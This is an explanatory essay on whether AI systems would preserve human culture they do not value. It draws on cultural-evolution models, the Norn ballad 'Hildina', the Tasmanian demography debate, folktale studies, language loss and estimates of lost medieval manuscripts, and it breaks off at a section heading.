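# Will AI systems preserve human culture they do not themselves value?

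## What would it mean for AI to preserve a culture it does not value?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to write, translate, recommend, store and explain much of what people read, watch and listen to. Chatbots summarise novels and teach languages. Recommender systems, which pick the next song or video on a streaming service, affect which works find an audience. Asking whether human art, stories, languages and moral traditions would last in the care of such systems raises an old question about how traditions pass from one generation to the next, and a new one about keepers that may not value what they keep. These questions apply both to present AI, which is mostly a medium that people decide how to use, and to later systems that might act with little human direction and have aims of their own.

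### How culture passes from person to person

People who study cultural change use "culture" to mean much more than the arts. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats as typical of the field, covers any information that can affect behaviour and that people acquire from one another through teaching, imitation or other social means. A cultural trait is one thing learned this way, such as a song, a technique, a word or a moral rule. The abilities to bake a Cornish pasty and to speak Cornish are both traits.

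Transmission is the passing on of a trait, and transmission fidelity is the probability that one act of copying reproduces the trait intact. Fidelity is often low. Someone who eats a friend's Victoria sponge and then tries to bake one will probably use a different recipe, even if the cake tastes much the same.

Random drift is change or loss by chance. Suppose a grandmother knows twenty songs and each of her three grandchildren learns a handful. The songs that none of them learned disappear from the family, even though nobody disliked them. Selection favours some traits over others because of what they are or who carries them. A home cook tries dozens of recipes and keeps making the few that are easy and tasty. People also tend to copy celebrities, or whatever most of their neighbours do, as the entry on cultural evolution in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes.

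Old stories stay recognisable even though people copy them poorly. The anthropologist Dan Sperber explains this with the cultural attractor, a form towards which a story or idea tends to move when people retell it many times. If someone tells *Little Red Riding Hood* badly, so that only one of the two characters comes out of the wolf's belly, listeners who retell the story will tend to bring out both, perhaps without noticing that they have repaired anything. An account of the idea on the website Edge describes the copying as noisy, with the noise biased in one direction. The bias comes from whatever the retellers have in common, such as the way human memory works, so a reteller with a different sort of memory might change the same story in a different direction.

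### Four degrees of preservation

"Preserving" a piece of culture can mean any of the following, and the difference between them is large:

- a record exists, such as a text or a recording, whether or not anyone uses it;
- people can find the record and understand it;
- the tradition is a living practice, which people still perform, speak or live by and teach to others;
- the tradition still shapes what people make and believe next.

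A ballad from Shetland shows that people can preserve words they barely understand. In 1774 George Low, a Scottish minister, visited the island of Foula and took down thirty-five stanzas from an old man, William Henry. The song, now known as "Hildina", tells how an Earl of Orkney carries off the King of Norway's daughter, and how she later burns her husband's killer to death. It was in Norn, the Scandinavian language of Orkney and Shetland, which was then close to extinction. Low almost certainly knew no Scandinavian (Barnes 2010, *The Study of Norn*), and he wrote down what he heard in English spelling. Henry did not understand the words much better. He could not give Low a literal translation, and his summary differed quite substantially in places from what he recited (Knooihuizen 2005).

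The record made in 1774 owed something to chance. Disease, probably smallpox, had devastated Foula around 1700 and possibly again in 1720, and Barnes thinks Henry may well have been a survivor from before the epidemic. The Norwegian scholar Marius Hægstad made the first serious attempt to interpret the text in 1900, 126 years after Low wrote it down. Henderson recounts in *Norn* that nobody remembered the song by the 1890s, when the Faroese linguist Jakob Jakobsen came to Shetland. The ballad had also never passed into English or Scots when Norn was replaced. Fischer, who calls it a part of Scottish heritage "frozen in space and time", compared it with Scottish ballads in *‘Hildina’* and found some shared motifs but no counterpart.

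Hamradun, a folk-rock band from the Faroe Islands, recently recorded a version of the ballad that is half in Norn and half in Faroese, set to its own melody. The band could not have done this without Low's manuscript. But the result is a new song made from a document, and no chain of singers connects the band to Henry. It also helped that Faroese is closely related to Norn, since a ballad in a language with no living relatives would have been less likely to be sung again.

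The four degrees also do not strictly build on one another, because a culture can keep some influence after the practice has ended. Nobody grows up speaking Norn, for example, but Norn names for birds and animals survive in Shetland speech.

### What "does not value" can mean

One way for a system not to value a culture, perhaps the most familiar, is to have no aims at all. It makes little sense to ask whether a photocopier cares about the ballads it copies, and what happens to the ballads depends on whoever uses the machine.

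An indifferent keeper does have aims, but they have nothing to do with ballads. It leaves the ballads alone while they don't interfere with those aims and discards them when it needs the shelf space. A keeper with a purely instrumental interest keeps them for the sake of something else, as a company might because subscribers pay to hear them. This can work well for a long time, but the care lasts only as long as the other purpose does and covers only what serves it. If the purpose were to study how people rhyme, for example, a good sample of ballads might do as well as the complete set. A hostile keeper wants the ballads gone and will work to get rid of them.

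Of these, only hostility implies an intent to destroy. Destroying things takes work, and an indifferent keeper has no reason to do it unless the material is in the way, so not valuing a culture does not imply destroying it. But many traditions need upkeep and can die of neglect. Henderson explains the decline of Norn by travel to and from the islands and by the prestige of Scots, which had become the language of the people in charge, without needing to suppose that anyone wanted Norn gone.

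But valuing a culture does not guarantee that someone will preserve it. Thomas Irvine, a Shetlander who began writing about the islands' traditions in 1814, had loved the old songs since childhood. His grandfather could speak Norn and recite whole ballads, but died in 1803 before anyone had written them down. Irvine regretted this, yet as Barnes remarks with some exasperation, he did not leave even a couple of lines of continuous Norn. Low, the outsider, left thirty-five stanzas. Low cared too, at least enough to take the trouble to write them down, but strength of attachment does not seem to explain why he copied at the right moment and Irvine did not.

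Attachment to a culture can matter a good deal when it leads people to work on preserving that culture. Jakobsen and other Faroese scholars saw Norn as a warning about their own language, which Danish overshadowed at the time. They worked on a standard spelling and promoted reading and writing in Faroese. It is now the language of the islands' parliament, schools and churches.

### How a language model learns, and from what

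How today's AI systems are made partly determines which of these descriptions fits them. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with more or less random weights and an enormous collection of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or fragment of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights reflect a great deal about grammar, facts, styles and stories. No particular place in them holds the text of a given ballad, although a model can often recite passages that occurred many times in its training text. Developers then adjust the weights further, for instance by having people rate the model's answers and rewarding the kinds that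 score well. Once the model is in use, people post some of its output online, where developers collect it along with other web pages to train the next model. A lineage of models is a series in which each model learns partly from the output of the one before. Fresh human data is text, images or sound that people make without copying a model and that developers add to the training of a later one.

### Machine culture

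*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) is the most widely used account of AI's role in cultural change. It defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and argues that AI affects all three processes by which culture evolves: variation among traits, their transmission, and the selection of some over others.

Their best example of variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it had given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The quality of professional play, as measured by a stronger program, had barely improved since 1950, but then it rose suddenly. This was partly because players copied AlphaGo and partly because they began to find moves unlike both the old human ones and the machine's. So a program with no attachment to the traditions of Go seems to have enriched them.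 Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from no human games and still rediscovered strategies that people had developed. This is encouraging only for traits that can be rediscovered. The rules of Go favour good strategies, so a capable player can find them again after everyone has forgotten them, but nothing comparable would bring back the words of "Hildina".

Brinkmann and colleagues think chatbots could greatly reduce the losses caused by drift as culture is transmitted, because a chatbot can to some extent both store information and answer questions about it, whereas a book can only store it. They mention attempts to use language models to revive nearly extinct languages. They also warn that models handle languages and communities poorly when there is little text to train on, so if members of a small community let a model polish their writing, it may lose what is distinctive about it. Bias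 could also either help or harm preservation. Machines and people differ in what they retain easily, so machines might maintain artefacts that people would lose, but more may also be lost each time something passes between the two.

Selection happens whenever a recommender system ranks songs, posts or people to follow. One such feature, on the social network X, disproportionately helped accounts that were already the most popular. Companies often tune these systems to hold users' attention because attention earns money, so the interest in culture is instrumental and belongs to the company, not the algorithm. People also select when they rate a model's answers or switch to a rival product. *Machine culture* treats it as inevitable that later models will train on a mixture of human and machine material, so model output will feed back into training. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*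 (2026) uses the same framework and raises the same concern about feedback, in which people's preferences shape models that then interact with people at scale.

Most of this is speculative. Brinkmann and colleagues call their summary of effects tentative conjectures, and they list as an unsolved problem how to separate the influence of algorithms from everything else that changes a culture. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) has since provided some experimental support. It describes thirty laboratory populations, each with five generations of eight participants. Half of the populations included three machines in the first generation and none afterwards. The machines' strategies could outlast the machines, provided that people seldom came up with those strategies unaided but found them easy to learn and pass on. In this experiment,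 people preserved culture that came from machines, and its survival depended largely on how easy it was to learn.

### A technology or an actor?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think the usual debate about whether large models are intelligent agents starts from a mistake. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price reduces what thousands of buyers and sellers know to one number, losing most of the detail, and nobody thinks the price wants anything. A large model condenses a huge body of human text in a similar way. Someone who asks it for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. In their view, the chatbot's personality is a storytelling device, in the same tradition as Hercules and Peter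 Rabbit.

If they are right, a language model is a technology like the photocopier or the printing press, and it makes little sense to ask whether it values a culture. It is more useful to ask who owns the models, who uses them and under what rules. Farrell and colleagues point out that print came to have editors, peer review and libel law because people worked to establish them. But even if models are only a technology, rare culture is not safe. Large models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, such as a ballad that survives in one garbled transcript. Farrell and colleagues accept that this might make culture more uniform.

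The disagreement is probably less deep than the vocabulary suggests. Brinkmann and colleagues also describe machines as cultural artefacts, which people compare, modify and eventually abandon, and none of their three processes requires a machine to care about the result. AlphaGo fits the technology view badly, because it surpassed human play by playing against itself, but Farrell and colleagues make their claim about large models trained on human material and allow that more agent-like systems may come. That allowance matters more now than it did in March 2025, because developers have built agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks, on top of the same language models. James Evans, one of the four authors, has since shifted his position somewhat. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Desikan and Evans (2026) still call AI a cultural and social technology,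 but they also describe the model as "a new actor" that rewrites the culture it measures.

*Technohybridism* (2026) claims that machine-made wording now contributes to language change, while people and institutions still do the selecting. This seems about right for most present uses of AI. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) goes much further and argues that a population of AI agents already meets the conditions for evolving on its own. The agents behave differently because their underlying models and instructions differ. Behaviour passes from earlier models to later ones, or between agents in conversation, and behaviour that helps its own spread becomes more common. If that is correct, such a population could take up human traditions, alter them and lose them without any of the agents having an attitude to them.

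## How do traditions die out when nobody sets out to destroy them?

People stopped singing the ballad "Hildina" although nobody banned it or, as far as anyone knows, disliked it. Researchers who model cultural change have found that a tradition may decline because people copy it inaccurately, because too few of them copy it, because it is hard to learn, or because it is no longer much use to them. The same risks would remain if machines took over some of the copying.

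### Errors and bad luck

The simplest case is a song that passes from one singer to one pupil, who later teaches one pupil in turn. If each pupil learns the song intact with probability s, it survives t copies intact with probability s^t. When s is 0.99, the song has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 copies. Raising s to 0.999 increases that chance to about 90%, but this only delays the loss, since the chance falls to about 37% after 1,000 copies.

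Most songs have more than one singer, which makes them much more likely to survive. If five separate chains of singers each pass on a song with a fidelity of 0.99, there is a 90% chance that at least one chain still has it intact after 100 copies. Extra copies can therefore make up for poor ones if the chains fail independently. But an epidemic like the one on Foula around 1700 could end most of the chains at once.

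Songs can also disappear even when everyone copies them perfectly. Suppose a song makes up a share p of all the singing in a district, and each of n young people learns one song at random from that singing. The probability that nobody learns this song is (1 − p)^n. With 20 learners, a song with a 10% share disappears in a single generation about 12% of the time, and a song with a 1% share about 82% of the time. With 100 learners, the common song is almost certain to survive that generation, while the rare one still disappears 37% of the time. Shares also change by chance from one generation to the next, so a common song can become rare and then vanish.

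Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives an example with spears. Of ten adults, eight make barbed spears and two make simple ones. If twenty young people each copy an adult at random, we would expect sixteen to make barbed spears. The number could fall to eight by chance, but a drop that large would happen only about once in 10,000 times. Smaller drops can add up over generations until nobody makes barbed spears, even if they were the better weapon.

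A tradition's survival depends on how many people learners copy, which may be far fewer than the local population. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows mathematically that one-to-many transmission, in which many people learn from the same person, can substantially lower this effective number. If every child in a town learns songs from the same schoolteacher, the next generation knows only the teacher's songs, however large the town is. The same reasoning applies to hand-copied books and to AI models trained on samples of other models' output.

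Henrich doubts that drift, or loss by chance, explains why useful skills disappear. People who live by the sea and have forgotten how to fish could work it out again, so a skill lost by chance ought to return eventually. Drift is also no more likely to remove complicated skills than simple ones. The point about reinvention applies less to a ballad, since people who have forgotten one are unlikely to compose it again.

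### When most learners fall short of their teacher

Henrich's own model deals with skills that are hard to learn. Suppose that N people make fishing nets, each with some level of skill, and every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. No learner copies the teacher exactly, and most end up less skilled. The most common result falls short of the teacher's level by an amount a, which is large for a difficult skill. Results vary around this with a spread b, and occasionally a learner makes a lucky mistake and ends up better than the teacher.

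Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards the high values. Two of its properties are enough to derive the model:

- the average lies 0.577b above the most common value;
- the best of N results lies, on average, b(0.577 + ln N) above the most common value, where ln is the natural logarithm.

In the present generation, then, the best net-maker is better than the average one by b ln N. This is what learners gain by choosing their teacher well. They then lose something in the copying, because the average learner ends up a − 0.577b below the teacher. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

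change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

With only one possible teacher, ln N is zero and the learners fall behind. With more potential teachers, the best one is likely to be better, but the benefit grows slowly. Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 helps only as much as going from 100 to 1,000. More surprisingly, skills improve faster when b is larger, meaning that learners' mistakes vary more, because a few of those mistakes are improvements. If everyone makes the same mistake, there is no better version for later learners to copy.

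Average skill holds steady when the two parts of the formula cancel, which happens at

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

A skill with a difficulty (a/b) of 7 needs about 616 learners to keep it going, and one with a difficulty of 9 needs about 4,550. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that simulates the learners one by one instead of using the formula, gives similar figures of about 639 and 4,806.

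If the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, the average level of the skill with a/b = 7 still rises, but by 0.5b per generation instead of 1.9b. For the skill with a/b = 9, a barely noticeable decline of 0.1b per generation becomes a decline of 1.5b. Its makers get worse until they settle for something easier to learn, such as a plain spear instead of a barbed one. A gifted person may reinvent the better version, perhaps many times, but the next generation of average pupils will lose it again.

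These figures are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate a and b for real crafts by experiment. Without such estimates, nobody can say whether making a particular basket or boat is a skill that needs 600 learners to survive or 6,000. The figures can also change, because better teaching can reduce the shortfall.

### What happened in Tasmania?

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge joined it to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea cut them off behind a strait some 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used only about two dozen kinds of tool. Their contemporaries across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

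Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones disappeared at roughly the same time, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. One archaeologist suspects that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case nobody gave up fishing. Stone tools, meanwhile, became finer. Henrich takes this mixture of loss and improvement as support for the model. The number of learners would also have been small, about 800 to 1,000, because the island had about 4,000 people at the time of European contact, including children, older people and whichever sex did not practise the craft.

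Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego to test whether the missing tools were simply not worth having in a cold, wet place. Tierra del Fuego is colder still, and its people lived on similar prey, but they had bows, barbed spears, nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps to make. There were also at least twice as many of them, and they stayed in touch with the mainland. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same abilities, and rejects the view of some earlier writers that Tasmanian history was a kind of mental decline. He attributes the difference in tools to the number of people who could learn from one another.

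Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and this account of Tasmania. Their archaeological argument is probably the more damaging. They argue that archaeologists can show Tasmanians giving up only one kind of artefact, the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. If difficulty decided what disappeared, the canoes should have gone before the points. Henrich, however, describes the canoes as crude rafts that women swam alongside and pulled, so the two sides disagree even about what the Tasmanians kept. Henrich also acknowledges that Tasmanians may never have developed most of the other items on his list, in which case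 those items are not lost traditions.

Vaesen and colleagues object on theoretical grounds that population size stops mattering in simulations where people copy only their parents, or whatever most others do. Ethnographers often report that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. The shape of the bell curve matters less than who copies whom, since *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, an earlier simulation study by Vaesen, largely reproduces Henrich's result with an ordinary bell curve, although a fall in population then does somewhat less harm. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a shrinking community must fall back on simpler techniques. If its nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100, it might practise more, trade more, or accept fewer fish.

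Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people usually learn from their parents first and then update if they see someone doing better. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for this. If a share q of learning is from the best practitioner and the rest is from parents, the change in average skill is q times what it was before:

change in average skill = q[−a + b(0.577 + ln N)]

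Everything happens more slowly, but the threshold N* stays the same unless q is exactly zero. This seems a good answer to the point about parents, especially as there is evidence that foragers such as the Aka of central Africa also learn from great hunters. It doesn't address the bone points. Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and remark that, theoretically, little depends on this one example.

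Their critics' complaints went beyond the one example. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to an earlier defence by Henrich, objects that models of this kind contradict data from hunter-gatherers in general. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation for how complex a group's culture is, and only two found the predicted link. Four of the other six found that complexity was associated only with environmental risk, such as the danger of food running out. Henrich and colleagues object that studies that found no link used census figures, when the theory is about everyone who shares information, including neighbouring groups. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because few researchers have measured how much neighbouring groups learn from one another.

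Some of the evidence that larger populations sustain more complex technology comes from the critics' side. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. In several laboratory experiments, larger groups also built and maintained more complex things than smaller groups. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which paper planes flew farther over successive generations of participants when each person could study one earlier plane, and no farther when each could study two or four. The extra planes may have overwhelmed people's memory. Those who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one plane, so most of the improvement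 may have come from trial and error.

Population size may also be a proxy for specialization. Larger societies have more specialists, who have more time to practise, and Vaesen and colleagues point out that this alone could produce richer toolkits. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* examines a danger of specialization. If only one guild knows a craft, the relevant N in Henrich's formula is the size of the guild. A guild of thirty can keep up a skill only if a/b is below about 4, even in a city of a million.

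Jean-Baptiste André offered a different explanation in ICCI's *Article for December* (2016), an online discussion of the dispute among researchers on culture and cognition. He suggested that people put effort into learning a difficult technique when they expect to get something for it. In a small population, people have few others to trade with, so fewer techniques are worth the effort, and complicated ones disappear even if copying is accurate. This might explain why Tasmanians kept canoes but not bone points. It also implies that a few people could keep up a very demanding craft if enough others wanted what they made, which Henrich's model would not predict.

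Henrich's mechanism seems sound when people must learn a difficult skill by watching the best practitioner. It is much less clear that it explains what happened in Tasmania.

### Why a story can survive bad copying

Vaesen and colleagues mention in passing that Aboriginal Tasmanians had a rich repertoire of songs, dances and creation stories, which observers could still describe in the 1830s. They offer this as another example of complex culture that outlasted the bone points, but Henrich's model may not apply to stories.

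One might expect them to. Many people in a village know a folktale, but folklorists think that its survival depends on a few expert storytellers, who play the same part as the best net-makers. A small population would have fewer of them, so its tales should become poorer. Acerbi, Kendal and Tehrani (2017), in *Cultural complexity and demography*, tested this with the Aarne–Thompson–Uther Index, a catalogue of more than 2,000 types of folktale from over 200 societies. They used only European and western Asian peoples, whose tales collectors have covered best, and they measured complexity at three levels:

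- how many types of tale a people has, counting animal tales and tales of magic separately;
- how many motifs, or basic plot elements, a tale of magic contains (a marriage between a human and an animal is one motif);
- how many smaller details appear in different versions of the same tale, for which they used 56 versions of *Little Red Riding Hood* and 700 of "The Kind and the Unkind Girls".

They then estimated how each measure changes with the logarithm of population size, allowing for the tendency of neighbouring peoples and speakers of related languages to share stories. A positive slope means the measure is higher in larger populations.

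| Measure | Slope | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Types of animal tale | 0.39 | 0.35 to 0.41 |
| Types of tale of magic | 0.21 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| Motifs in each tale of magic | −0.05 | −0.07 to −0.03 |
| Details in *Little Red Riding Hood* | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Details in "The Kind and the Unkind Girls" | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.12 |

Larger populations have more tales, but their tales are no richer, and their tales of magic have slightly fewer motifs. Estimates based on populations around 1900, closer to when collectors wrote down many of the stories, gave similar results with wider margins of error.

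These results could mean that a small people loses whole tales because at some point nobody happens to tell them, while the tales it does go on telling keep their shape, but the study cannot establish this. Acerbi and colleagues point out that larger peoples usually occupy more territory, so their longer lists may combine several regional traditions, and that folklorists may have collected from them more thoroughly. The intervals for the two individual tales are also wide enough to hide a small effect. The objection about census figures applies here too, since the number of Italians is a poor guide to how many storytellers ever heard one another.

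Still, Acerbi gave a good reason in the ICCI discussion to expect a tale's shape to be stable. Mistakes in making a tool are more or less random and usually harmful, so the tool survives only if people copy it closely. A folktale consists largely of things that are easy to remember and hold attention, and each teller rebuilds it from these. This makes the tale's usual form a cultural attractor.

A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose we measure how far each version of a tale has moved from its usual form, and every retelling adds a random error of typical size 1. If tellers copy whatever they heard, the errors accumulate, and after 100 retellings the tale will typically be about 10 units away. Now suppose that each teller also unknowingly undoes half of the existing distance. The tale then typically stays about 1.2 units from its usual form, whether people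 retell it ten times or ten thousand, even though each teller still makes random errors of the same size. The formula s^t is too pessimistic for a tale like this because it treats every error as permanent.

This may be how some stories have lasted so long. Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016), in *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, traced tales back through the family tree of languages, using methods biologists use to reconstruct the history of species. But an attractor protects only the details that tellers would put back if they were lost. It might restore the rescue in *Little Red Riding Hood*, but it would do little to preserve an unusual name, a local joke or the exact wording of a stanza. These may be what a community most wants to keep. An attractor also can't preserve a tale that people have stopped telling.

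The result for folktales may not apply to other arts either. *The role of population size in folk tune complexity* (2022) notes that studies of technology typically find more complexity in larger populations, while studies of language find the opposite. Complexity is also hard to measure. In the ICCI discussion, Piers Kelly objected that both sides of the Tasmanian debate judge a bead necklace by how hard it is to make, although its meaning to the wearer might have been far more elaborate. Such meanings seldom leave a trace in the ground, so people may have lost many of them without archaeologists being able to tell.

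### Traditions that people give up

All the losses described so far are failures of copying, in which somebody would have carried on the tradition if they had learned it, or learned it well enough. People also stop doing things they know how to do. Early in the twentieth century, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers collected cases of "useful arts" that had vanished from Pacific islands. Canoes disappeared from some islands because everyone who could build one had died. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (Zhang and Mace, 2021) points out that circumcision also died out on some islands, even though its former practitioners were still alive.

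Zhang and Mace use "cultural extinction" for the loss of anything from a single practice to a whole language or a people's way of life. Their main point is that it need not involve any deaths. English replaced Celtic languages across much of Scotland in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries with little change in who lived there. Even after a defeat in war, survivors have often joined the winning group and raised their children in its customs, so their descendants may be numerous and prosperous without knowing any of the old songs.

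Languages are especially prone to dying out unintentionally because their usefulness depends on how many other people speak them. Suppose a share x of a town speaks the old language, that speaking it is worth x to each person, and that speaking the new one is worth 3(1 − x), because it also opens up trade and schooling. The two are equally attractive when x is 75%. Below that, people have reason to switch, and everyone who switches makes the old language less useful to the rest. At 70%, a large majority still speaks the old language, but it is already dying out. Real people can speak both, which may slow or stop the decline. Unlike drift, this kind of loss has a direction and speeds up as it goes, and neither accurate copying nor a large number of learners prevents it.

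An influx of newcomers can also end a custom, even if the custom's advantages have not changed. Among the Mosuo of southwest China, husbands and wives traditionally stayed in the households where they were born. When a village of Pumi, whose wives moved in with their husbands' families, migrated into a Mosuo area in the nineteenth century, it gradually adopted the Mosuo custom. More recently, large numbers of Han Chinese have moved in, and the Mosuo custom is giving way to couples setting up their own homes. In a model that Zhang and Mace describe, a mixture of two such customs is unstable, and which one survives depends partly on how common each was at the start.

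People do not always give up traditions by free choice. From the 1960s to the 1990s, many thousands of settlers moved onto the lands of the Casiguran Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. The forest and the game dwindled, and the Agta turned to paid work. About a third of the women of childbearing age married outsiders, and another third left the area for jobs. The particular communities that ethnographers had studied no longer exist. Each woman who left may have had sensible reasons, but land-grabbing, kidnapping and murder had partly shaped her options. Zhang and Mace describe people as giving up traditional ways "willingly or unwillingly". Contact with outsiders does not always have such effects. Markets transformed traditional networks of cooperation among the Machiguenga of Peru, for example, but there is little evidence that they did so among the Tsimane of Bolivia.

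Zhang and Mace estimate that there are about 6,000 living languages, down from perhaps 12,000 to 20,000 before farming spread, and they repeat a projection that 90% will be extinct or moribund (no longer learned by children) by the end of this century. The projection comes from older work by Michael Krauss, Daniel Nettle and Suzanne Romaine, and it looks too high as a forecast of outright extinction. The figures Zhang and Mace use class about 3,000 languages as endangered, so the projection would require children to stop learning another 2,400, none of them currently listed as endangered, within about eighty years. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,511 languages and expected more than 1,500, a little under a quarter, to be lost by the end of the century unless people intervene.

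The two figures are closer than they look because they count different things. A language becomes moribund as soon as children stop learning it, but its youngest speakers may use it with one another for another sixty years.

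## How much of the written past survived, and did the people who kept it value it?

A written story can survive even if no one tells it, as long as one copy lasts. "Hildina" survived that way for well over a century. Researchers have used counts of surviving manuscripts to estimate how much medieval writing has disappeared. Most of this work covers tales of knights and heroes, such as King Arthur and Charlemagne, which people across Europe copied by hand before printing arrived around 1450.

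### Estimating the number of lost works

Ecologists who survey a forest always miss some of its rarer species, so they have methods for estimating how many they missed. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) applied one of these methods to medieval fiction, treating each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting of it. Its lists contain 799 works in six languages, preserved in 3,648 manuscripts. Of these works, 326 survive in only one manuscript and 143 in two.

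The estimate depends on those last two numbers. If many works survive in one copy and few in two, then a lot of works came close to disappearing, and others probably did disappear. To put a number on this, suppose that every work could expect m of its copies to survive, and that each copy survives or perishes independently of the rest. The probabilities that a work has no, one or two surviving copies are then roughly e^(−m), m·e^(−m) and ½m²·e^(−m). Squaring the probability of one copy and dividing by twice the probability of two gives the probability of none, whatever m is. So:

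lost works = (works with one copy)² ÷ (2 × works with two copies) = 326² ÷ 286 ≈ 372

There would originally have been about 1,171 works, of which 68% survive. The margin of error runs from about 63% to 74%.

In reality, some works were much more likely to survive than others, which makes the formula underestimate how many were lost. Suppose the expected number of surviving copies is one for each of 100 popular works and 0.1 for each of 100 obscure works. About 127 of the 200 works would be lost, but the formula would give only about 56, because so few of the obscure works would survive to be counted. Kestemont and colleagues therefore present their survival rates as upper limits. The limit of 68% is probably still too high, since it pools six literatures that survived at very different rates. Applying the formula to each language separately and adding up the results gives about 494 lost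 works, which lowers the limit to 62%.

A related method estimates the number of manuscripts by calculating how many more copies someone would have to find before every missing work had turned up at least once. This gives an original total of about 40,600, of which 9% survive. Book historians had already arrived at about 7% for medieval manuscripts in general by checking old library catalogues against the books that still exist. A work is much more likely to survive than any particular manuscript of it, because one remaining copy is enough.

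### Why Irish tales survived better than English ones

The survival rates for the individual languages, which are also upper limits, vary widely.

| Language | Surviving works | Known from one copy | Known from two copies | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 39% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49% | 8% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 54% | 5% |
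| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77% | 17% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79% | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81% | 19% |

English works survive in about 2.6 manuscripts on average and Irish works in about 2.4, but 61% of the English works survive in a single manuscript, compared with 37% of the Irish ones. Surviving French works average 6.6 manuscripts each, but nearly half of all French works may have been lost.

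Kestemont and colleagues think part of the explanation is evenness, or how equally copies are spread over works. Suppose 100 manuscripts contain ten works, and each manuscript has a 10% chance of surviving. If every work has ten copies, we would expect between six and seven works to survive. If one work has 91 copies and the other nine have one each, we would expect only about two to survive, although the expected number of surviving manuscripts is the same. Medieval French literature was large, but many of its works existed in very few copies. Irish and Icelandic scribes seem to have spread their copying more evenly across works.

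This explanation is less independent of the survival rates than it looks, because both come from the same counts of surviving copies. It also doesn't explain why some literatures were more even. Kestemont and colleagues note that island ecosystems tend to be more even than mainland ones, and in their simulations random copying produced more even results when each person had fewer contacts. But England is also on an island, and its literature fared worst.

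Daniel Sawyer, one of the researchers, offers other reasons for the low survival rate of English tales in the University of Oxford's *Everyone has heard of King Arthur*. Few people outside England learned English in the Middle Ages, and English romances are now held in a narrower range of libraries than French or German ones. Sawyer suggests that close ties with the continent may have kept English literature from developing the evenness of the other islands' literatures. Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries may explain less of the loss than we might expect, because monastic library catalogues rarely listed heroic tales in English. Including fiction written in England in Norman French brings the survival rate closer to those elsewhere. People in Ireland and Iceland went on copying books by hand long after printing had taken over in most of Europe, which may have given them a practical reason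 to look after old manuscripts.

Some stories survived because people had translated them. *Saved in translation?* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2026) examines chivalric stories that existed in both French and Dutch. Scholars can identify 38 of them today, and the paper estimates that there were originally at least 57, with a wide margin of error from 45 to 165. Most of the missing cases are probably lost Dutch versions of French stories that we still have. A story was less likely to disappear from both languages than from one, so translation improved its chance of surviving. The romance of *Torrez* survives only in Dutch, although an old library inventory mentions the French original.

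A translation preserves the plot better than the words. In the Dutch romance *Florigout*, an evil lord has a monkey called Surleboye, which sits in a tree and blows a horn. The name probably comes from the French *sur le bois*, "in the tree", which the translator seems to have mistaken for a name.

### What happens when people stop copying

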